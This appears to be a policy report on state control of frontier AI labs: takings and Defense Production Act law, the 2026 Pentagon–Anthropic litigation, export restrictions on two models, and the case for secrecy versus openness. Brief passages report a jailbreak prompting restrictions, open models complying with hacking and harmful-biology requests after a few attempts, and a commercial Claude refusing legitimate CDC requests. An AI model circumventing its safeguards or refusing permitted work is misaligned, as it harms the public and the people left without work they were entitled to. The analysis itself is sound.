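In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the government test data to sell pesticides, and the government used some of it to assess competitors' products and could disclose it to the public. The Court held that this could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality. The government owed nothing for data submitted later, when the law openly allowed such uses.

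If a licensing law made clear in advance that labs must give regulators certain secrets in return for permission to sell a model, a lab that applied anyway would have a weak claim to compensation. xAI has argued that a California law forcing AI developers to disclose information takes its trade secrets. Lawfare reports that a federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secrets, and that xAI appealed.

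In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced together the information from interviews and unclassified sources. The judge ruled in March. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

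The judge's order is evidence that courts may suppress even privately produced research when they fear mass death. But a statute specifically allowed his order. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, where the government had no such statute, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. A president trying to censor AI research today would have a case more like the Pentagon Papers one.

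### An order to hand over the weights and stop publishing

Suppose a lab builds a model that is better than any other at attacking computer systems, and the president orders the lab to hand over the weights and stop publishing its research. Whether the order is legal depends on how much it demands.

| What the government demands | Strongest legal basis | Main obstacle | What it would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
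| Priority use of the existing model | Defense Production Act | Few, if the lab already sells access | The contract price |
| A copy of the weights | Defense Production Act, stretched | The lab sells access, not weights | The value of a license |
| Sole possession of the weights | A new act of Congress | *Youngstown*, until Congress acts | The model's full market value |
| No access for foreigners | Export controls | Exemptions for published work | Usually nothing |
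| No publication at all | A new act of Congress | The First Amendment | Unsettled |

A lab has a weaker objection to handing over a copy of its model if it has already installed the model on a customer's machines. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so government lawyers could argue that labs now supply copies of their models.

Courts measure compensation by what the owner loses, not what the government gains. Suppose a lab expects its model to earn $10 billion in profit before a better one replaces it. If the armed forces take a copy, and the lab's only loss is a defense contract that would have earned it $300 million, it can claim about $300 million. If the government also bans all other sales, the claim rises to about $10 billion. Neither figure includes the model's value as a weapon, so the government might get a decisive military advantage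 for about $300 million. A court might also refuse to compensate the lab for better models it could have built with this one, because nobody could prove what they would have earned.

A court might not act in time to protect a lab's model weights. Disobeying the Defense Production Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a lab to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. Truman seized the steel mills on April 8, 1952, a trial judge ruled against him on April 29, and the Supreme Court did so on June 2. Truman could then return the mills, but if officials copied a lab's weights on the first night, a judge could order them to delete every copy and would have trouble checking that they had. The lab's best chance is therefore to get a hearing before it hands anything over. It would argue that the harm is irreversible,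 and the government would reply that money can make up for it.

A lab that wants to publish its research has a timing advantage over the government. Officials have to stop the lab before it posts the work, but the lab can ask to have a ban lifted at any later time.

A lab may comply without going to court. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat itself changed Anthropic's behavior. A government can also pressure a company by shutting it out of federal contracts, as the US government tried to do to Anthropic by calling it a supply chain risk. Legal limits protect a lab most when it can afford to lose the government as a customer and spend months in court.

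A government that won would still have only a model. jhallard, who worked at a frontier lab, calls it "a depreciating asset" and expects it to fall behind the best commercial systems within about three months. To stay at the frontier, the government would need the staff, and many of the most important researchers are rich enough to leave. In jhallard's scenario, the remaining employees work less hard, investors worry about political risk, and the lab loses the money and customers it needs for the next model. This is a good reason not to seize a lab that sells chatbots, but it matters less if a single model is powerful enough to win a war or can continue the research without the staff.

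### Can researchers protect their work?

The easiest precaution against government use of research is to refuse public money. When a university or company makes an invention with a federal grant, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives the government a permanent free license to use it. Defense contracts also often give the government broad rights to the software they fund. A researcher who dislikes military uses therefore has reason to hesitate before accepting even the mild funding that McGinnis proposed, although few academic groups can afford to refuse public money.

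Contract terms give a lab some protection against a buyer who needs its cooperation. A company may usually refuse a priority order from a buyer who rejects its regular terms, so a ban on certain uses is easier to defend if it already applies to every customer. A clause written only for the Pentagon looks more like a negotiating position. The Pentagon first accepted Anthropic's restrictions, then decided in January 2026 that all its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". The terms helped by forcing an open dispute, but they could not settle it. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI instead.

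License terms do little to restrain someone who already has a model's weights. Meta's license for its published Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one for military intelligence, and Meta had no practical way to stop them.

Moving abroad to avoid government control works best before researchers have built anything the government would want to take. A researcher with only general skills can leave the United States freely, but one who carries controlled code or weights needs an export license. A new lab would also need chips, which American export rules cover in many countries, and a host government that doesn't want to control the research itself. Britain, for example, already has some powers to do so. It can order patent applicants to keep inventions secret, use patents without the owner's consent and block the sale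 of AI companies on security grounds. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner, so both governments can put pressure on it.

Spreading the work across several countries can prevent one government from suppressing it, but may make it easier for some government to get a copy. Suppose a lab keeps full copies of its weights in five countries, and each government has an independent 10 percent chance of seizing the copy on its territory. The chance that all five seize theirs is only 1 in 100,000, so the model would almost certainly survive. But the chance that at least one government gets it is

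1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With a single copy in one country it would have been 10 percent.

The lab could instead encrypt the weights and split the key into five parts, any three of which unlock them. At least three governments would then have to seize their parts:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%

The true risk would be higher if the five countries were close allies and acted together. The lab also has to unlock the weights to run the model, and whenever it does so in a data center, the local government has a chance to take them. A split key therefore protects a model in storage much better than one in use.

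Publishing early is the most reliable way to prevent a monopoly. A secrecy order is useless once thousands of people have the work, as the government found in the *Progressive* case. Publication also usually stops others from patenting the same idea. The First Amendment gives publishers some protection, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that it covers computer source code. It is unsettled whether it also covers model weights, which are numbers that no person can read as text.

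But publication does not keep the work out of military hands. A researcher who posts a model to stop the US Army from having it alone gives it to every other army too, as well as to criminals and terrorists. This may be reasonable for a general method with many peaceful uses, especially if several states would soon discover it anyway. Publishing the weights of a model that can attack power grids could do more harm than the seizure it was meant to prevent. Publication also keeps only the released version public, and a government with more chips can improve that version in secret and keep the result to itself.

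## What happened when the US government intervened in 2026?

In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its Claude models. In June the government ordered the company to deny foreigners access to two newer models. Officials used procurement law in the first case and export law in the second, although Congress had not designed either to settle who controls advanced AI.

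### Anthropic's two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the Pentagon dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

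Anthropic's policy let military customers use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

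In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

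The Pentagon's account is different. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control beyond its usage policy.

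Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the conversation, and Amodei told officials that the company did not object to the operation.

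### The deadline and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose description the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

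Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with it.

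The formal justification came afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. The Pentagon nevertheless told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The company had to challenge the two designations in different courts because Congress requires appeals under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

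| | The 2011 law | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise "subvert" it | Among other things, "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

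### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Anthropic sued on March 9, and on March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2011 law. Her final ruling in August went against the government on nearly every claim.

She held that the 2011 law was about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. In her view, an AI supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by insisting on a contract term or asking awkward questions.

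The government's explanation of the danger also changed during the case. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The Pentagon also tests every new version before using it. Government lawyers then argued that the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin replied that any AI supplier could do that, and that Anthropic differed only in having publicly criticized the Pentagon.

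She also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The notices to Congress were supposed to discuss milder measures and explain why they would not work, but they did neither.

Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution, both by denying Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it and by retaliating against it for its speech. She pointed to Hegseth's attack on the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and to Michael's statement that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. In April, while officials were still defending the designations in court, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its restricted model for finding software flaws. Lin thought nobody would do this with a company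 they suspected of sabotage.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. That is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, since the refusal and the criticism came at almost the same time and are hard to separate. But it doesn't do much to justify banning Claude from the housing finance agency, or telling a company that sells boots to the army not to use Claude in its offices.

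The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the order to contractors. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lawfare had noted early on that the 2011 law does not apply to other agencies, so a government-wide ban needed another legal authority.

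Anthropic did lose one claim, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, because it had not shown this clearly enough. The ruling also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government, still thought Lin had gone too far. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

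### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Fox News reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory".

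On September 25, in case No. 26-1049, the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. As Bot Mutiny describes the opinion, the argument runs as follows:

1. Under the 2018 law, a product is a risk if "any person" could "manipulate" how it is built or how it runs and so stop it from working.
2. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do when it trains each new version, so it could make Claude refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary.
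3. The company's motives are irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
4. The Pentagon could therefore treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, even if the company acted from "noble intentions".

Anthropic had answered that it has no hidden switch to turn Claude off. Katsas replied that the Pentagon needs new versions and cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". He also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

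The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The Pentagon had given no advance notice, saying the matter was urgent. The majority considered any mistake in doing so harmless, because Anthropic received the evidence on March 19 and answered it, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reverse his decision.

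Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. In her dissent, she pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the same list as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read "manipulate" to mean something similarly deceptive, which would exclude a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

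Katsas is right that training can make a model refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with officials to fix this. But every lab trains its models, so on his reading the secretary could find the same risk in any of them. Anthropic differed from other labs because it had refused a contract term. If that is enough to justify finding a risk, the 2018 law gives the Pentagon a powerful threat to use in negotiations, as Henderson feared.

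The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2011 law. But the two courts also drew opposite conclusions about speech and notice from largely the same events. One reason is that Lin was judging the social media posts and the sweeping bans, while the D.C. Circuit was judging one exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. A contract term is a more believable reason for officials to exclude a supplier than to tell the whole government to boycott it.

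### Appeals

Neither ruling is likely to be final. On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also complained that an American company now gets less chance to respond than alleged foreign terrorist groups do. The Pentagon declined to comment.

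The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

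Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling stops the Pentagon from enforcing the wider boycott and agencies from carrying out Trump's ban.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12 the government issued an export-control directive covering two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic had to keep both from foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers. A business that sells access over the internet seldom knows its customers' citizenship, so it would struggle to exclude only foreign nationals at short notice.

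The concern arose from a disputed report of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Almost every model has some jailbreaks, so the existence of one matters less than whether it gives people a dangerous ability they could not get from other models, and whether the lab can block it quickly. The government published no reasons that would let outsiders judge either point.

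The government lifted the restrictions around June 30. Supporters of the order can say that officials acted quickly on a possible danger and stopped when it had passed, while critics can say that a danger that disappeared in 18 days did not justify cutting off every customer. Without the evidence, the short duration is consistent with both views.

Banning foreigners from using the model was an awkward way to deal with a jailbreak. American criminals could still use the same technique, and foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the flaw could not access the model. The order makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign spies or armies. They may also have chosen it because export law was the quickest tool available.

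Courts have little power to review export controls. Even if they had treated this order like the Pentagon's bans, they might not have helped in time. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first court order from Lin, nearly as long as the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

People who want more public control of AI can fairly object that an unelected executive was setting limits on an elected government. If mass surveillance with AI should be illegal, a ban by Congress would be better than a restriction in one supplier's contract, which competitors might not copy. Anthropic's best reply is that "any lawful use" offers little protection while the law is out of date, but that is also a reason to update the law.

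*When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, from the think tank AEI, argues that it is reasonable for the state to decide which lawful military uses it wants, but not for the Pentagon to retaliate against a company that refuses the deal. On that view, the Pentagon was entitled to buy elsewhere, and it could have done so through ordinary procurement. It instead used a law that officials had rarely invoked, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

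The Pentagon could have bought elsewhere without much difficulty. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Competition meant that the armed forces did not have to depend on one company's moral judgment. It also meant that Anthropic's refusal could not prevent the uses it objected to unless other labs refused too.

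Both conditions would change if one lab built AGI well before its rivals. No other supplier could provide the same abilities, so the lab's refusal would matter more and the government would have a much stronger reason to take control. State ownership would avoid the dispute, but it would also remove a company that could refuse the government. Libertarians who worry about obedient machines replacing soldiers can reasonably count Anthropic's two exceptions as a small example of the check they want to preserve.

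They can also fairly cite the government's conduct as evidence of how officials use discretion. Within four days, the same official threatened to compel a company to serve the military and ordered the military to expel it. But this is weaker evidence for keeping the state out of AGI research, because the Pentagon acted as a customer and a gatekeeper to other customers, without owning or running a lab. Any state with an army and a border would have similar powers, even if it never funded or licensed research. In California, additional laws limited those powers, including free-speech rights and rules about notice.

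### The courts were a partial check

Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about them. The government replied that the company's revenue and valuation had grown anyway. But the growth came after Lin had blocked the penalties, so she gave this argument little weight, and her intervention probably mattered a good deal.

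The courts reviewed what officials had the power to do, but could not settle the underlying dispute. Judge Lin could stop the government from punishing the company, but could not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's terms. Neither court decided whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons, and the D.C. Circuit gave officials wide discretion to judge the danger themselves.

The gap is larger for decisions about releasing a model or withdrawing it from sale. The executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary review before release, so it gave neither side a procedure for handling a jailbreak found in a model that customers were already using. A law could name the official who decides, require written reasons that omit only the dangerous details, end the restriction on a set date unless a court extends it, and give the lab a hearing within days. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision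 on the 2018 law, a hearing held after the Pentagon has excluded a company can make up for the lack of one beforehand.

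## Does keeping methods and models secret make AGI safer?

The US government restricted two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026, but labs restrict access to their own work all the time. Most leading labs no longer explain how they train their best models, and they guard the weights. This secrecy can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals for a while, and it can let a careful lab slow down without losing its lead. It also shuts out people who might find a model's flaws, and it may leave one company or government with abilities that nobody else has. The value of keeping methods and models secret depends on how long the secret lasts and what people do in the meantime.

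### Sharing benefits, tightening the race

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the fullest early analysis, treats openness as several separate choices, because a lab can publish its science but hide its code, or hide both and still explain its goals.

Openness about science means publishing ideas such as a new training method. Ideas are easy to copy, so publication lets more people use them and saves researchers from rediscovering what others already know. Bostrom expects this to do good in the near term. The long-term effect is less certain, because a company that cannot profit from one discovery may invest less in the next. Publishing also helps labs hire talented researchers, who want to build reputations and prefer employers that let them.

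Openness about source code has much the same effects, but it also helps people who could not rebuild a method from a description.

The danger comes in the last stage before AGI or superintelligence. If every lab has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, and more labs will be close behind the leader. Bostrom imagines an AI that works but needs another six months of effort before anyone can control it. A lab with a year's lead can do that work, but a lab with only a month's lead has to skip it or let a less careful rival go first. The leader faces the same choice if the only known safety measure makes its AI a hundred times slower.

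The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. When two teams have the greatest possible enmity and neither knows its own or the other's capability, both choose complete safety if capability can vary between 0 and 2. If shared methods halve that range, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent.

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else. He also welcomes openness about goals, because competitors who know what a project is for and expect to share in its benefits have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

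He sees a case for publishing early and closing later, since anything labs release long before AGI will have spread by then anyway. But a lab that can close whenever it likes hasn't promised to share AGI, and that promise is one of the main attractions of openness.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whom one wants to help. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today has more reason to favor openness, because faster progress might lengthen their lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe, which Bostrom thinks a tighter race makes more likely.

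### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing AI research can both enable misuse and help prevent it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest comparing how much publication would help attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. They gain most if they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain a lot if a good defense is possible, enough people will work on it, and everyone at risk can easily adopt it.

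Computer security experts usually favor disclosing software flaws, and an example shows why. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs on a million computers. Attackers have a 5 percent chance each month of finding it themselves. The program's maker needs a month to write a fix. Ninety percent of users install the fix at once, and the rest take two more months. We can measure the exposure in computer-months, where one computer-month is a month in which one computer has the flaw and attackers know about it.

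| What the researcher does | Expected exposure |
|---|---|
| Tells nobody for two years | About 10.5 million computer-months |
| Publishes the flaw at once | 1.2 million |
| Tells the maker, then publishes with the fix | 250,000 |

Staying silent is the worst option because attackers will probably find the flaw eventually, and nobody will have fixed it. Telling the maker first is the best, with an expected exposure of only 50,000 during the month of waiting (5 percent of a million) and another 200,000 from the slow users.

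AI has made the last option less safe. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) describes how an open-weight model called GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. If attackers can read a fix two weeks before anyone can install it, the exposure in the example rises from 250,000 to 750,000 computer-months. The remedy is to shorten that delay, since hiding the flaw for longer would still be worse.

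Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that other fields work like software. A better uranium centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but does not help anyone build a shelter. People who misuse AI often exploit human habits that are hard to change. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

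By 2026 the most worrying proven ability of AI models was attacking software, the field where defenders gain most from disclosure. But publishing a model that finds flaws is different from publishing a single flaw. Software makers can fix one flaw in weeks, but a strong model may find thousands at once, and attackers need only one that is still unfixed.

### Why some developers hold back

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis of the rival lab DeepMind wrote to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. He warned that publishing AI openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Hassabis included a link to an essay on the subject, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever summarized its argument for Musk:

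1. AI might improve very suddenly, in what people call a hard takeoff.
2. A safe AI might be harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. In that case, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enormous computing power to build an unsafe AI.

Sutskever concluded that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show that Musk had never expected the company to give AGI away.

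Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI's early openness is therefore weak evidence that its founders thought openness made AGI safer.

The argument is reasonable if takeoff is sudden, but secrecy may not stop the person the argument is about, someone with enormous computing power. Such a person probably runs a large company or a state, and large companies and states are the rivals best able to rediscover or steal a method. Secrecy works better against people with fewer resources, who are dangerous mainly if someone gives them the finished weights.

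The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, applied secrecy to safety research. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI announced that its researchers would keep most results to themselves unless they expected a specific safety benefit from releasing them.

MIRI's staff feared that an idea about controlling AI might also help someone build it, and they compared two advances in mathematics to explain why. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it could not speed up a race to build AGI. Probability theory also helps people reason carefully, but it became a foundation of machine learning. MIRI could not predict which of these its own ideas would resemble. Its researchers also reported that they had been avoiding promising ideas for fear of where they might lead, and that they thought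 more freely in private.

MIRI openly acknowledged that it expected the policy to make it harder to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism from outside. In 2020 MIRI moved away from this research after disappointing progress, and other scientists could learn little from the attempt because they had seen so little of it.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos was narrower and had a clearer purpose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a consortium called Project Glasswing, so that its members could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Two months later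 it released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

This was closer to telling a software maker about a flaw before telling everyone else than to permanent secrecy. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019, when it released its GPT-2 model in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Two students could not have rebuilt Mythos, because training a frontier model now costs far too much. A restriction on a frontier model can therefore last longer than GPT-2's did, at least until a well-funded lab catches up.

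### Can labs keep the secret?

Withholding weights achieves little if a rival can steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues of the research organization RAND defined five security levels, each for a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
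| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A lab reaches a higher security level by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. Nevo and colleagues expected SL5 to require years of work and help from governments.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Lisa Thiergart pointed out that the labs do not say publicly which level they have reached. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. Anthropic said in 2025 that the security standard for its strongest models was not meant to stop state programs aimed specifically at the company. The two flaws that an OpenAI researcher described to Harris and Harris would also have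 been serious failures at SL3, because any employee could have exploited one of them. This evidence is patchy and partly out of date, but it suggests that no lab could count on keeping its weights from a determined major power.

Methods are even harder to protect than model weights, as researchers warned Harris and Harris in interviews. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways for attackers to get at them. A lab can keep its weights in a few secure places, but its methods are spread across code, messages and people's memories. Stolen methods also stay useful for longer than a stolen model, because the thief can use them to improve every model it builds afterwards.

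Secrecy at this level keeps out most criminals and the honest researchers who respect it, but the foreign intelligence agency that worries Aschenbrenner most may still get in. If it does, the lab has given up outside help without keeping its lead over China.

### What openness protects

Outsiders are especially useful for finding safety problems. Bostrom observes that developers can more easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works, because tests of ability give them clearer feedback. People who did not build the system are less likely to share the builders' optimism. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some research, including part of its own, also requires access to model weights.

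Published weights alone let researchers study how a model behaves and look inside it, but not fully check how its developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the details of the training data that a standard definition of open source requires.

Openness also helps defenders who are not on a lab's list of partners. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software was unlikely to get into Project Glasswing, but either can download an open model and run it privately to search for flaws. AISI adds that no company can later change or withdraw such a model.

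The same freedom helps attackers, because the developer can no longer cut off their access and they can often remove the model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a test in which GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, refused none of the requests for help with computer attacks or with biology that could have harmful uses. AISI found that another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied after a few more attempts.

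Many people support openness mainly because they fear monopoly. When OpenAI began, Musk said the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had superhuman power. Openness also lets people own their tools and use them without a company's permission. Mozilla gives smaller examples of this, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has hardly any commercial market.

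This is a good argument for open models at present, but a weaker argument that they would protect against a monopoly on AGI. Publishing an algorithm does not give people the data centers to run it, so Bostrom expects influence to depend more on who has computing power, and most people have very little. Many labs building on the same published code might also produce AIs with the same hidden flaw, and those AIs would do little to keep each other in check. Still, even a weaker open model gives the public some alternative if a leading lab or a government misuses its position.

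### What does a lead of three to seven months buy?

Several researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open model's score on a broad set of tests and looked for the date when a publicly sold closed model first matched it. Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using only cybersecurity tests, and AISI ran its own comparison.

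| Measurement | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, all abilities, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, all abilities, December 2026 | Ergo (American, from Amazon) | 177 days |
| Barry, cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4–7 months |

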